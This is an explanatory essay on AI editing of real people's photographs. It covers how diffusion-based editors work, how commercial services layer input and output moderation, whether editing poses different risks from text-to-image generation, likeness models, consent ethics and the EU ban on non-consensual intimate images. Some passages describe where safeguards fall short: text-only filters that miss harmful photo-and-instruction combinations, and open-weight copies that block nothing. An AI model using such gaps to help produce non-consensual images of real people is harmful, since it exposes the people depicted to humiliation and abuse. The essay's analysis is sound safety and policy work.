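# Instruction-driven editing of real people's photographs: how its safety problems differ from those of image generation

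## How a model edits a photograph on request

In instruction-driven image editing, a user gives a generative model an existing picture and a request in ordinary language, such as "replace the background with a beach". The model returns a new picture that should carry out the request and match the original everywhere else. The user does not need to draw an outline or know how to use editing software. The technique dates from 2022, and the big chat assistants have offered it as a standard feature since 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) reports that the company's image tools produce 4 billion images a week, but gives no separate count of edits.

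Editing a photograph of a real person involves a subject, who appears in the photograph, and an uploader, who gives the model the photograph and the instruction. The two are often the same person, as when someone tries out a haircut, but they can also be strangers. The model's inputs are identical in both cases.

### From a sentence to a picture

In the simpler case, text-to-image generation, a model makes a new image from a written description, with no source photograph.

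Photo editing systems usually use a diffusion model. To build one, developers add random noise to a very large set of captioned images and train a neural network to predict the noise from each noisy image and its caption. They vary the amount of noise from a light grain to pure static. To generate a picture, the trained network starts with pure static and a caption. It uses the caption to predict which part of the static is noise, the program removes a little of that noise, and the network runs again on what remains. After dozens of rounds, the result is a picture that fits the caption. Different starting static produces a different picture.

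Doing this on every pixel would be slow, so most such models work on a compressed version of the image, called a latent. A separate network, the variational autoencoder (VAE), has an encoder that turns an image into a latent and a decoder that turns a latent back into pixels. In Qwen-Image, an open model from Alibaba (Qwen Team, 2025, *Qwen-Image Technical Report*), the encoder turns each block of 8 by 8 pixels into one position holding 16 numbers. This reduces a 1024 by 1024 colour image from about 3.1 million numbers to about 262,000. Text-to-image generation uses only the decoder, at the very end, since there is no picture to encode.

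(Newer models, Qwen-Image among them, use a variant called flow matching. The developers draw a straight line from the noise to the finished latent and train the network to predict the direction of travel along it. For anyone using the model the procedure is much the same: begin with noise, take steps, decode.)

One further device matters, because editing needs two copies of it. In classifier-free guidance the network makes its prediction twice at every step, once with the text *c* and once with a blank ∅, and the program then exaggerates the difference:

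$$\tilde{e}(z, c) = e(z, \varnothing) + s\,[\,e(z, c) - e(z, \varnothing)\,]$$

Here *z* is the noisy latent and *e* is the network's estimate of which way to move it. With *s* = 1 the formula gives the ordinary prediction. A larger *s* pushes the picture harder towards the text but makes the results somewhat less varied.

### Adding the photograph

SDEdit, a 2021 method for editing photographs with a diffusion model, added noise to the photograph and then denoised it under a new caption, so the user had to describe the whole desired picture. In *InstructPix2Pix* (2022), Brooks, Holynski and Efros found that SDEdit had trouble preserving identity when the change was large. Their model needs only the photograph and an instruction. The survey *Diffusion Model-Based Image Editing* (2024) credits this model as the first to learn editing from human instructions. For a picture of a dog, the survey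 gives "Remove the hat" as an example of an instruction and "A puppy with a hat and a smile" as an example of a description.

To learn editing, a model needs examples that each contain an image before the edit, an instruction and an image after the edit. Such examples are hard to collect at scale, so Brooks and colleagues generated them with two other models. They first worked only with text, fine-tuning OpenAI's language model GPT-3 on 700 examples they had written by hand. Each example contained a caption, an instruction and the caption as it would read after the edit. GPT-3 then generated instructions and edited captions for a large collection of captions from the web. For a caption about a girl riding a horse, it might generate the instruction "have her ride a dragon" and change the caption to match.

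Next they had Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model, generate an image from each caption. Two captions that differ by a word can produce quite unrelated images, which would not train an editing model to leave the rest of a photograph unchanged. So they used Prompt-to-Prompt, a technique that reuses some of the first image's internal attention weights in generating the second, to keep the same layout. The right amount of reuse varies with the edit, and they had no good way to know it beforehand, so they generated 100 pairs of images for each pair of captions, varying the amount of reuse at random, and kept at most four. They selected these using CLIP, a model that measures how well images and texts match, to find pairs in which the change in the image agreed with the change in the caption. The resulting dataset had 454,445 examples.

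None of the training pairs contained a real photograph, but the captions came from the web, and some of them name real people. One sample instruction is to make a named actress, arriving at an awards ceremony, look like a zombie. Surprisingly, the finished model still worked on real photographs.

Brooks and colleagues started with the trained weights of Stable Diffusion and made a small change to the network. They ran the source photograph through the VAE encoder and attached its latent to the noisy latent as extra input channels. The new connections were set to zero, so the model began training as a plain text-to-image generator and learned to use the photograph from there. The instruction replaced the caption as the text input. Training took about 25 hours on eight graphics processors, and a single edit took roughly nine seconds.

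With two inputs there are two things to exaggerate. The editor therefore has two guidance weights, $s_I$ for the image *I* and $s_T$ for the text *T*:

$$\tilde{e}(z, I, T) = e(z, \varnothing, \varnothing) + s_I\,[\,e(z, I, \varnothing) - e(z, \varnothing, \varnothing)\,] + s_T\,[\,e(z, I, T) - e(z, I, \varnothing)\,]$$

The first bracket measures the photograph's effect on the prediction, and the second measures what the instruction adds to it. These subtractions require predictions made with one or both inputs missing. To train the network to make them, Brooks and colleagues blanked only the photograph in 5 percent of training examples, only the instruction in another 5 percent and both in a further 5 percent.

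A toy example applies the formula's arithmetic to invented numbers to show what the weights do. Suppose the instruction is "make her hair red" and only two numbers describe the network's estimate, one for the pull towards red hair and one for the pull towards the subject's actual face. With both inputs blank, the estimate is (0, 0). With the photograph alone, it is (−1, 4), because the photograph shows brown hair and her own face. With the photograph and instruction together, it is (1, 3.8). The instruction has reversed the pull on the hair and, as a side effect, slightly weakened the pull towards her face.

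| Image weight $s_I$ | Text weight $s_T$ | Pull towards red hair | Pull towards her face |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3.8 |
| 1 | 5 | 9 | 3 |
| 1 | 10 | 19 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 5 | 8.5 | 5 |

Doubling the text weight from 5 to 10 makes the hair much redder but reduces the face's resemblance to the original by a third. Raising the image weight by half restores that resemblance and makes the hair only slightly less red. Real latents have many thousands of numbers, and the side effects are much less neat, but Brooks and colleagues measured the same trade-off: the more closely their outputs followed the edit, the less they resembled the input. They got their best results with text weights between 5 and 10 and image weights between 1 and 1.5, but still adjusted both by hand for each picture. Even then, the model sometimes changed far more than the instruction called for, and it could not alter the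 viewpoint.

### One model for both jobs

The systems that replaced InstructPix2Pix generate and edit with a single model, and they pass the request to a language model that can also process images. Qwen-Image, the best documented of these, encodes the source photograph twice. A vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL, processes it together with the instruction and outputs a representation of what the scene contains and what should change. A VAE encoder also compresses the photograph into a latent, which the model places next to the noisy latent, with a position label to distinguish the source image from the edited one.

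The Qwen Team found that the first route improves instruction following, while the second helps the output stay faithful to the photograph's appearance and structure. The team credits the second idea to FLUX.1 Kontext, an editor from the company Black Forest Labs. The team's stated aims include changing someone's hair colour without altering the face and changing a pose while maintaining identity. Developers treat identity preservation, meaning how recognisable the subject remains after an edit, as a mark of quality.

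A model of this kind redraws the whole frame, including the parts that nobody asked it to change, so no region of the result is a straight copy of the original file. The Qwen Team tested how closely their VAE reproduces an image that it only encodes and decodes. On a standard set of small images it scored 33.42 decibels, which corresponds to a typical error of about 5 brightness levels out of 255, a difference few people would notice.

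The account of diffusion above does not fit every editor. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the image generator it launched in March 2025 is part of the chat model itself and can take images as inputs and transform them. The addendum calls the generator autoregressive, which means that it produces an image piece by piece, each piece depending on those before it, whereas the company's earlier DALL·E was a diffusion model. It is hard to tell which method most closed systems use. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026), a paper on protecting photographs from such editors, points out that outsiders cannot make any claims about the architecture of a commercial editor.

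By late 2026 the main commercial models are OpenAI's GPT Image, which reached version 2.6 in November, Google's Gemini image models, better known as Nano Banana, and Grok Imagine from Elon Musk's company xAI. None is clearly ahead. Journal du Net's *GPT-Image 2.5 vs Nano Banana 2* (2026) compared two of them in four tests, from pure generation to montages of several reference pictures, and neither won all four. There are also open-weight editors, whose parameters anyone can download and run, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit. FLUX.1 Kontext comes in both open and closed versions. *ROVER* (2025), a benchmark of image models, covers several more editors, including Step1X-Edit, which also uses a multimodal language model to interpret the instruction.

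OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) advertises better preservation of the subjects in reference photos and more reliable editing over several turns. In multi-turn editing, each result can become the source for the next request, so small edits add up.

### The system around the model

When someone edits a photograph in a chat app, the deployed pipeline may include safety filters and API wrappers as well as the model. In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this whole pipeline the editing *system* and sort its responses into three kinds. The system may allow the request and return an edited image. It may refuse, returning no edited image for policy reasons. Or it may fail with a technical error, which reveals nothing about policy, although an unexplained error can hide a block.

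OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, from September 2026, sets out the layers of one such system in order:

1. A language model checks the request against policy before anything reaches the image generator.
2. A second model, which OpenAI calls a safety reasoning model, examines all the text and images that go into the generator and can stop the process there.
3. The image model produces the picture.
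4. The safety reasoning model examines the finished picture before the user sees it and can withhold it.

OpenAI also attaches signed metadata about the image's origin, under an industry standard called C2PA, and an invisible watermark in the pixels.

Editing changes the design of the second layer. A text-to-image service has only words to check at that point, while an editing service also has a photograph. The September card lists a combined analysis of input images and prompts, meant to catch malicious edits. OpenAI's April summary of the layers for the previous version, ChatGPT Images 2.0, did not list this analysis, though the monitor it described already handled image inputs. Other companies publish less about their pipelines. Nasery and colleagues describe the major commercial editors as moderating both the uploaded image and the output, and they build their protective method on the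 check of the uploaded image.

All of these layers run on the company's servers, except for any caution the developers have trained into the model itself. Anyone who downloads an open-weight editor gets the model and can leave out the rest. Alibaba sells access to its editor through a programming interface and also gives away the weights, so the two versions can be compared directly. Yang and colleagues tested both to isolate the effect of the server-side layers, and the local copy blocked nothing.

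### What sets it apart from older kinds of editing

Inpainting is the technique most similar to instruction-driven editing. The user marks a region of the picture, traditionally by drawing a mask, and describes what should fill it. The mask determines where the change goes, whereas in instruction-driven editing the model has to work that out from the user's sentence. This is why OpenAI's *GPT Image 2.5 prompting guide* recommends stating both what should change and what must stay the same. Face swapping only puts the face from one picture onto a person in another, and the user gives no instruction beyond choosing the two pictures. In retouching by hand, a skilled person makes each change.

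A single product can now fall into several of these categories. OpenAI's *GPT-Image-2.5 Flare* page lists inpainting as a feature of a model that also takes plain instructions, and an editor that accepts several reference pictures can combine people from different photographs. The useful way to distinguish the categories is by what the user must supply, which for an instruction-driven edit is one photograph and one sentence.

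Yang and colleagues write this as a function. An editing system *S* takes an image *I* and an instruction *T* and returns a response:

$$R = S(I, T)$$

A text-to-image system *G* has one argument fewer:

$$R = G(T)$$

Image generation and editing both also depend on the random noise at the start, so the same photograph and instruction can produce many different edits. Developers build the distinction between generation and editing into their software. OpenAI's *Image generation* guide lists separate endpoints for generating images from a text prompt and for modifying existing images. The open model that *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026) presents edits whenever it is given a reference image, and otherwise bypasses the VAE encoder and generates from the text.

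An editing instruction is seldom complete without the photograph. In *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*, Willison (2026) tested the new model by uploading a line chart of spending on coding agents with the request "add a raccoon scientist studying the chart thoughtfully". The model returned the chart with a raccoon in a lab coat in front of it. Without the upload, "the chart" would refer to nothing in particular, and a generator would have to make one up. Similarly, a request to change "her" clothes or "his" expression can be worded identically for a consenting adult, a stranger or a child, and only the photograph shows who it is about. Yang and colleagues give the example of a user who uploads a violent image and asks the system to improve its quality. A filter that examines only the text can't detect the problem, because the instruction itself is unobjectionable.

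## The argument that editing is a separate problem, and the cases that test it

A company that runs a text-to-image service already has rules, filters and tests for it. If editing uploaded photographs raises the same safety problems, the company can extend them to the new feature. If it raises different ones, the company needs something else. The argument for a difference combines points that Yang and colleagues, Nasery and colleagues and OpenAI make separately. It has five premises:

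1. An edit request about a person supplies that person, in the photograph. A text prompt produces a likeness only if the model has already learned the person's face.
2. One photograph and one sentence are therefore enough to target a private person.
3. An edit can do harm even when the photograph and the instruction each look harmless, and neither shows whether the subject has given permission.
4. The result keeps true detail from the source photograph. This makes it more credible than an invented picture and harder to classify as real or fake.
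5. Someone can protect a photograph before posting it. Text-to-image generation offers no such opportunity.

### How a model comes to know a face

A text-to-image model can draw a particular person only if training has linked a name to that person's face. Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2025), in *How Many Images Does It Take?*, estimated how many training images this requires. They define an imitation threshold:

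$$k^* = \min\{\,k : \mathbb{I}(M_k(p)) = 1\,\}$$

Here $M_k$ is a model whose training data include *k* images of the person, *p* is a prompt containing the person's name, and $\mathbb{I}$ equals 1 if the person is recognisable in the result.

Measuring the threshold directly would mean training a series of models from scratch, so *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?* instead compares different people within finished models. For the first version of the paper (2024), the researchers took 400 celebrities and 400 politicians, estimated how many pictures of each person were in the training data, and generated 1,000 images of each. A face-recognition model then scored how closely the generated faces matched the real ones. Scores were close to zero for people with few training images, then jumped at 234 images for politicians in two early versions of Stable Diffusion and at 527 for celebrities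 in a later version. The 2025 version, which covers artistic styles as well as faces, puts the range at 200 to 700. As a check, the researchers trained models on subjects absent from their original training data, and the thresholds were within 10 percent of the estimates.

These thresholds apply to groups, and not necessarily to each individual. One woman had 706 training images and the likeness was still poor, perhaps because only six of them showed her alone. The models are also old, and Verma and colleagues do not claim that the thresholds apply to other models. It is hard to say how many people current commercial models can draw from a name, but few private people have hundreds of captioned portraits in a training set.

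Developers can also reduce what a generator learns about people. OpenAI reports that it filters the training data for its image models to remove some personal information. Such filtering doesn't help against an upload, because the uploaded photo already contains the face. Nasery and colleagues write that the commercial editors let any user upload any image. This is enough to support the second premise, and the evidence that people exploit this ability comes mainly from cases of sexual abuse.

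### What the photograph adds

Suppose someone uploads a photograph of a colleague and asks the editor to turn the coffee cup in his hand into a glass of whisky. The photograph and the instruction are each harmless, and with most photographs the result would be too. But if the colleague is an airline pilot in uniform, the result could get him fired. Checking the photograph and instruction together might detect the uniform, though tests by Yang and colleagues suggest that commercial editors respond mostly to the instruction's wording. Checking the inputs cannot establish whether the pilot asked for the picture himself, as a joke.

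Permission only partly separates editing from generation, because a text prompt that names a senator doesn't show whether the senator agrees, either. But a company can check a name against a list of people who have opted out. In its March 2025 addendum on GPT-4o, OpenAI let public figures opt out of having the model generate them. To apply an opt-out to an unnamed face in an upload, a company would have to run face recognition on its users' photographs, which is itself a privacy problem.

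The fourth premise is that an edited photograph can show real details of the subject's life, such as her kitchen, her scar and her wedding ring, which a text-to-image model would have to invent. Although the editing model redraws the whole frame, these details can survive well enough for a friend to recognise them, and OpenAI says newer editors preserve more of them. Viewers seem likely to trust such a picture more than a wholly invented one, but this is a guess, and pure generation is also becoming more realistic.

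The problem with classification is easier to establish. The label "Made with AI" fairly describes a picture that a model invented, but it also applies to a portrait with one blemish removed or with handcuffs added, so viewers can't use it to judge which parts to believe. A useful label would have to record what changed, which makes this a question of provenance.

A photograph can be protected in advance because an attacker has to give the editor that particular file. Nasery and colleagues describe an image owner who alters a picture slightly before posting it, without knowing which editor an attacker will use. When an image is generated from a text prompt, there is no file to alter. But the fifth premise overstates this contrast, since the same paper mentions Glaze and Nightshade, tools that artists use to alter their work so that image models have trouble imitating their style. These tools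 interfere with training, so they come too late for a model that has already learned the style. Altering a photograph also comes too late for copies that are already online, and it is of little use if a determined attacker can defeat the protection.

### One model, and the people it already knows

One objection is that a strict separation looks artificial, because the leading commercial editors also generate images and apply much the same filters to both functions.

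When OpenAI launched GPT-4o image generation, it set a separate rule for editing photographs of children but not for editing those of adult public figures. Users could generate a photorealistic child from text but could not edit an uploaded photograph of one, even though the same model did both jobs. To enforce this rule, OpenAI built a classifier that sorts uploads into three groups: no photorealistic person, a photorealistic adult, or a photorealistic child. In a test on close to 4,000 images, the classifier caught 97 percent of the photorealistic children. About a fifth of the images it labelled as children were something else, because OpenAI had tuned it to treat doubtful cases as children. For adult public figures, OpenAI applied the same safeguards to pictures generated from text as to edits of uploaded photographs.

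Public figures are a problem for the first premise. OpenAI acknowledges in the addendum that GPT-4o could often depict a public figure from a text prompt alone. The company's earlier DALL·E models came with measures meant to block images of all public figures, which would have been unnecessary if the models had not learned their faces. The first premise therefore separates public figures from private people, and only indirectly separates editing from generation. A film star is exposed to both techniques, while a dental receptionist is exposed mainly to editing. Someone defending the argument can accept this and restrict the claim to private people.

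That line may shift. According to OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, the product's thinking mode can use live web search data in image generation. OpenAI does not mention looking up photographs of people. But if a generator could do that, a user could target anyone with a findable portrait by name alone, because the system would supply the photograph instead of the user.

### Likeness models

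Users can teach a model someone's face themselves. The usual technique is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of extra weights on pictures of one subject and leaves the open model's original weights unchanged. This produces an add-on file, and anyone who downloads it can generate that person from text, in any scene, as often as they like.

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied how common these likeness models had become by the end of 2024. On Civitai, a site for sharing image models, they found 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity". Users had downloaded these models 14.9 million times since November 2022, and 80 percent of the models were LoRA files. The researchers also manually reviewed 15,349 variants of two popular model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and the larger platform Hugging Face. They classed about 2,080 of these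 as models of identifiable people, 96 percent of whom were women. They found no mention of the subject's consent in the descriptions they examined.

Some of the most popular models used about 200 photographs of the subject, but many needed as few as 20. One video tutorial promised a finished model in 15 minutes on a computer with 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a well-equipped hobbyist could own. These figures don't conflict with the threshold of several hundred images, because Verma and colleagues measured ordinary training on a huge mixed dataset and excluded this kind of targeted training.

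It is less clear how often likeness models depict private people. Hawkins and colleagues traced 46 of the 100 most downloaded models to film and television, 25 to music, 14 to adult entertainment and 13 to internet personalities. But the "Celebrity" tag was applied loosely, and one of its subjects had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. 404 Media's *Giant AI Platform Introduces ‘Bounties’ for Deepfakes of Real People* reports that at least one user offered a reward for a model of a private person with no significant online presence. Hawkins and colleagues counted only public files, and someone who trains a model of a former partner doesn't need to publish it. The researchers also generated no images, for ethical reasons, so their numbers don't show how good the likenesses are or what people made with the models.

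The collection that was counted has also since moved. In May 2025, Civitai announced that it would ban models of real people, partly because of pressure from payment processors and new legislation, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In an update to their press release, *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025), Hawkins and colleagues welcomed the decision and expected all the models in their study to disappear from the site. But users downloaded the files before the ban took effect and reuploaded more than 5,000 of them, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

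Likeness models refute the first premise if it means that generation cannot depict someone the developer's model never learned. They do less damage to the idea behind it, because a likeness model also starts from photographs of the subject, although it needs twenty instead of one, and needs them during training instead of with the request. If the boundary were redrawn between pictures made from somebody's photographs and pictures made without them, likeness models would fall on the same side as editing. Even protection in advance might apply, since whoever trains the model needs usable files. In other respects likeness models behave like generators. The model invents the scene, the prompt describes all of it, and the person typing the prompt may never have had a photograph of the subject.

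### Retouching by hand, and the question of cost

People altered photographs long before AI models could, and Hawkins and colleagues note that some used Photoshop to make non-consensual intimate images. A skilled retoucher starts with a picture of an existing person, can choose anyone as a target, can combine harmless elements into something damaging, and keeps the true detail. The first four premises therefore apply to retouching, and only the fifth does not, because a perturbation designed to confuse a neural network does nothing to stop a person editing by hand. So even if the argument separates instruction-driven editing from text-to-image generation, it barely separates such editing from retouching.

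The change is in the effort required. *OpenAI's new ChatGPT image generator makes faking photos easy*, a December 2025 news article, describes the process as reduced to typing a sentence. The table compares the options, using Verma and colleagues' estimates for training images, Hawkins and colleagues' estimates for likeness models, and the 15 to 30 seconds that Nasery and colleagues give for a request to a commercial editor.

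| Method | Photographs the user needs | Time | Skill and equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text prompt with a name | None, if the training data held a few hundred | Under a minute | None |
| Likeness model | About 20 or more | About 15 minutes of training | A tutorial and a powerful graphics card |
| Instruction-driven edit | One | 15 to 30 seconds | None |
| Retouching by hand | One | Depends on the job | Practice and editing software |

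A sceptic can read this as showing only that editing is an easier way to do something old. On that view, the alternatives are getting easier too, and a difference of degree does not make editing a separate problem.

The strength of this objection depends on who the subject is. When an attacker needs only one usable photograph instead of 20, the people newly exposed are those with a single staff portrait, those who stay off social media, and children who appear in one class picture. The change is drastic for them, because a method that needs 20 photographs cannot be used on them at all. For someone with a public account full of selfies, 20 photographs are about as easy to get as one, so the attacker saves only a quarter of an hour and the need for a graphics card.

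Whether editing is a separate problem also depends on what "separate" means. A convincing fake does the same damage to its subject however it was made. But a regulator who wants to know how many people can make one, and of whom, mainly needs to know what it costs. Nasery and colleagues likewise say they aim to raise the attacker's cost, and they leave complete protection against strong attackers as an open problem. The third premise, though, has little to do with cost, because a filter that examines only text will miss the pilot's uniform however much the edit costs.

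### Four cases on the boundary

The premises can come apart, and some common uses of image models satisfy only some of them.

| Case | Supplies a real person | One photograph is enough | Harm can lie in the combination | Keeps true detail | Allows protection in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference photograph used only for a face | Yes | Yes | Less often | Face only | Yes |
| Photograph turned into video | Yes | Yes | Yes | Appearance, not events | In principle |
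| Edit that changes only the background | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, for the person | Yes |
| Edited image of a person who does not exist | No | No | Yes, but nobody's permission is at stake | No | No one needs it |

**A face in a new scene.** A user uploads a portrait and describes an entirely new scene for the person to appear in. This feels like generation to the user, but OpenAI groups it with editing, under a capability that takes one or more images and produces "a related or modified image". The two premises about targeting apply in full, since the user needs only a portrait of a stranger. But the prompt has to describe the whole scene, which gives a text filter far more to examine than in the coffee cup case. The room, clothes and company are also invented, so the picture has less true detail to make it convincing.

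**Photograph into video.** The opening frame can be an accurate picture of the subject while everything the subject then does is made up. The fourth premise is awkward to apply here because the true detail lends credibility to events that never took place. According to the *Sora 2 System Card*, OpenAI restricted uploads of images featuring a photorealistic person when it launched this video model in September 2025. It treated the source photograph as a hazard in its own right, much as it had with pictures of children. The subject could still alter a photograph in advance, but a perturbation that stops a photo editor may not stop a video model.

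**Only the background changes.** All five premises apply to this request, the most ordinary of all, though it may look like the safest because the user asks for no change to the person. Moving a man from his garden to the door of a clinic, or to the front row of a rally, misrepresents him without deliberately altering his face. The image is convincing because his face is accurate. A safeguard that checked for altered faces or bodies would find little to flag, and the instruction would name only a place.

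**A person who does not exist.** If the source image is itself AI-generated and resembles nobody, no real person is targeted or needs to give permission. An edit can still produce hateful or violent material, and OpenAI blocks sexual content involving minors whether or not the child is real. But most of the argument for treating editing as a separate problem no longer applies, and a system may not be able to tell when this is the case. OpenAI's upload classifier predicts whether a picture contains a photorealistic person, not whether that person exists. Research on refusals can blur the same distinction. Yang and colleagues drew half of their 660 source images from AI-generated pictures, which is reasonable for measuring how editors handle unsafe content but tests less directly how they protect real people. An uploader can also claim that the woman in a photograph was generated, and the system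 has little way to check this unless the file carries a reliable record of its origin.

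## Whose consent an edit needs

Suppose a nurse lets a colleague photograph her at a leaving party, and later lets the hospital put the picture on its website. A former patient downloads it and asks an AI editor to move the party onto the ward, so that the nurse seems to be drinking in front of the patients. The nurse is the subject, the colleague is the photographer and the former patient is the uploader. Permissions to take, publish and alter a photograph are separate. The nurse gave the first two, but nobody asked her for the third, and the colleague could not have given it for her. A photographer usually owns the copyright in a picture and can license other people to adapt it, but that licence covers only the photographer's own rights.

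The nurse did not accept this risk by agreeing to publication, even if she knew that strangers can download pictures. She could look at the original picture and decide whether she minded strangers seeing it, but she could not judge an altered version that did not exist yet. An editor can also make any number of other versions from the same file.

Publishing does seem to permit some alterations. The hospital can crop or brighten the picture without asking again, because anyone who agrees to appear on a website expects such edits. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Commissioner-initiated complaints concerning X Corp.’s and X.AI LLC’s compliance with PIPEDA* (2026), a set of findings on xAI's chatbot Grok, sets a similar limit. The office reasons that people mostly post pictures for an unrelated purpose, such as sharing a holiday with friends, and do not expect a stranger to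 turn them into sexual images. It adds that the person in the picture may not have posted it.

Politicians are a good test of this reasoning because they have agreed to publication about as fully as anyone can. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites known for deepfake pornography and similar material for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found "gateway" pages for 22 members, which show a link to an AI undressing tool next to the member's biography, social media accounts or official portrait. Parliaments publish official portraits for newspapers and voters to use, and a member's agreement to that does not extend to use with an undressing tool.

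### Why altering without asking is wrong

Philosophers give different reasons for requiring consent, and which edits need it depends on the reason. Most of their work is about deepfakes (realistic synthetic pictures, video or sound of real people), and much of it is about pornography.

De Ruiter (2021) argues in *The Distinct Wrong of Deepfakes* that deepfakes are morally suspect but not wrong in themselves. A deepfake is distinctively wrong when it portrays people in ways they would be unwilling to be portrayed. De Ruiter also considers whether it deceives viewers and what its maker intended. The paper holds that our image and voice are so closely tied to our identity that protection against realistic manipulation of them should count as a fundamental moral right.

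This explains the nurse's complaint well, but unwillingness is too broad a test in some cases and too narrow in others. A minister would be unwilling to appear asleep at a summit in an obvious satirical montage, but most people would allow the montage anyway. Someone else might like an edited picture of herself and still object that nobody asked her.

*Deepfakes at face value*, by the Oxford philosopher Kirkpatrick, takes up the second problem. Kirkpatrick thinks a deepfake can be wrong even when it causes no harm and damages no interest except the person's interest in having authority over the permissible uses of their own image. Accounts based only on harm or other interests cannot explain such a case. On Kirkpatrick's account, the former patient wrongs the nurse even if he deletes the picture unseen. But nobody has complete authority over their image, since cartoonists and press photographers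 use other people's likenesses every day without permission. The account therefore depends heavily on how it separates those uses from the ones that need consent.

Carl Öhman approached the matter from the opposite direction, by asking whether the common intuition about deepfake pornography is consistent. The philosophy blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2020) discusses the puzzle, which Öhman calls the pervert's dilemma. It has three parts:

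1. Making deepfake pornography of someone without consent is wrong, even if the maker never shows it to anyone.
2. Having a private sexual fantasy about someone is normally not wrong.
3. If both stay private, there is no morally relevant difference between them.

At least one of these must be false. Öhman rejects the third, but only by considering deepfake pornography as a social practice, because a single picture and a single fantasy are hard to tell apart. As a practice, deepfake pornography helps to degrade women as a group, which private fantasy does not do in the same way.

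When Öhman explained *Introducing the Pervert's Dilemma* to Malbas (2019), a deepfake meant a video in which an algorithm had put one person's face over another's. Instruction-driven editing makes the dilemma sharper, because typing a sentence takes hardly more effort than having the thought. But it also weakens the dilemma's third part, the claim that there is no morally relevant difference between a private deepfake and a fantasy. A fantasy leaves no file, while an edited picture can leak, and if the editor is an online service, a company has already received the subject's photograph.

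The figures for the European Parliament fit Öhman's claim about women. Shultz and colleagues linked 50 members to deepfake pornography, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women in the parliament. They found manipulated sexual images of eight members still online, and all eight were women. But an account based on harm to a group leaves out the person in the picture, who presumably objects on her own behalf. It also doesn't cover the case of the nurse, whose picture is not sexual.

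In *Deepfakes, Pornography, and Consent*, Benn tries to supply the missing complaint by arguing that making a sexual image of someone requires its own consent, separate from any consent to the acts it shows. In ordinary pornography people usually give both consents together, which makes them easy to confuse. A deepfake involves no sexual act to consent to, but making the image still requires consent. This is close to the distinction between the three permissions, applied only to sexual images.

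A last account treats the edit as a breach of privacy. Under Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, using information violates privacy when it breaks the norms of the setting in which someone shared that information. The theory handles ordinary edits better than the other accounts do. It permits brightening the nurse's staff-page picture but not using it to fake a scene on the ward.

This account has two difficulties. The first is that privacy normally protects true information, but the body in an undressed picture is generated by the model and is not the subject's own. The Canadian office answers this by treating a false picture of an identifiable person as information about that person. The second difficulty is harder to answer. Norms can change, and if people came to expect strangers to edit their pictures, an account based on existing expectations would provide fewer grounds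 for objecting. This is a good reason not to rest the whole case on what people expect.

### The permission in European law

These accounts disagree about satire and harmless edits. They agree about realistic sexual images made without consent, and EU legislators have largely limited themselves to such images. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) adds two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. One concerns intimate images of identifiable people, and the other child sexual abuse material. Neither was in the European Commission's original proposal of November 2025. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) traces them to the negotiating positions that the Council and the Parliament adopted in March 2026. Both prohibitions have applied since 2 December 2026.

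The first prohibition covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio of a person's intimate parts, or of a person engaged in sexually explicit activity, unless that person has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation". Most of these adjectives also appear in EU data protection law. The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch's *Addition to the AI Act* (2026) had asked in April for a very similar standard of free, informed, context-specific and explicit consent, in a ban that excluded depictions of people who do not exist.

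The last five words of the standard matter most for editing because they tie consent to one particular act of generation or manipulation, which makes them a legal version of the third permission. A woman has not consented to an AI-made nude just because she once posed nude for a photographer or agreed to an earlier AI-made nude.

The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give examples of what the ban covers. The table applies those examples to edits made without the subject's consent.

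| Edit | Within the ban? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A clothed person made realistically nude | Yes | Intimate parts exposed |
| A clothed person put in a bikini | No | Intimate parts stay covered |
| A realistic nude in an impossible setting | Yes | The person has to look real, but the setting does not |
| A cartoonish or physically impossible body | No | Not realistic |
| An existing nude photograph made more revealing | Yes | Exposure increases |
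| An existing nude photograph with a new background | No | Exposure stays the same |
| A nude of an invented person | No | No identifiable person |

Because the ban omits bikinis, it does not cover many of the pictures that made Grok notorious in the winter of 2025–26. In an analysis cited by the Canadian office, the nonprofit AI Forensics found that more than half of a sample of over 20,000 images showed people in minimal attire. The subject of such a picture did not agree to it and may find it humiliating. Other laws may still help her, since the regulation does not affect national rights over one's image and privacy.

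The nude photograph with a new background falls under a separate clause. Under it, a system does not count as manipulating material if it neither increases the exposure of intimate parts nor alters the nature of the sexual activity shown. The recitals give changing the background, adding a text heading and adjusting contrast or brightness as examples. Without the clause, an ordinary photo app could break the law by sharpening a couple's own pictures. But the clause applies whether or not the subject consented. If someone uses an editing tool to move a teacher in a leaked nude into her classroom, the picture becomes far more damaging, but this part of the law does not apply to the tool.

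The clause surely doesn't excuse putting a new face on an existing pornographic picture, though a very literal reading might allow it because the amount of exposed skin stays the same. The person whose face is added was not exposed before, and the result is a newly generated intimate image of that person. Official guidance that settled the point would still help.

#### What providers and users must do

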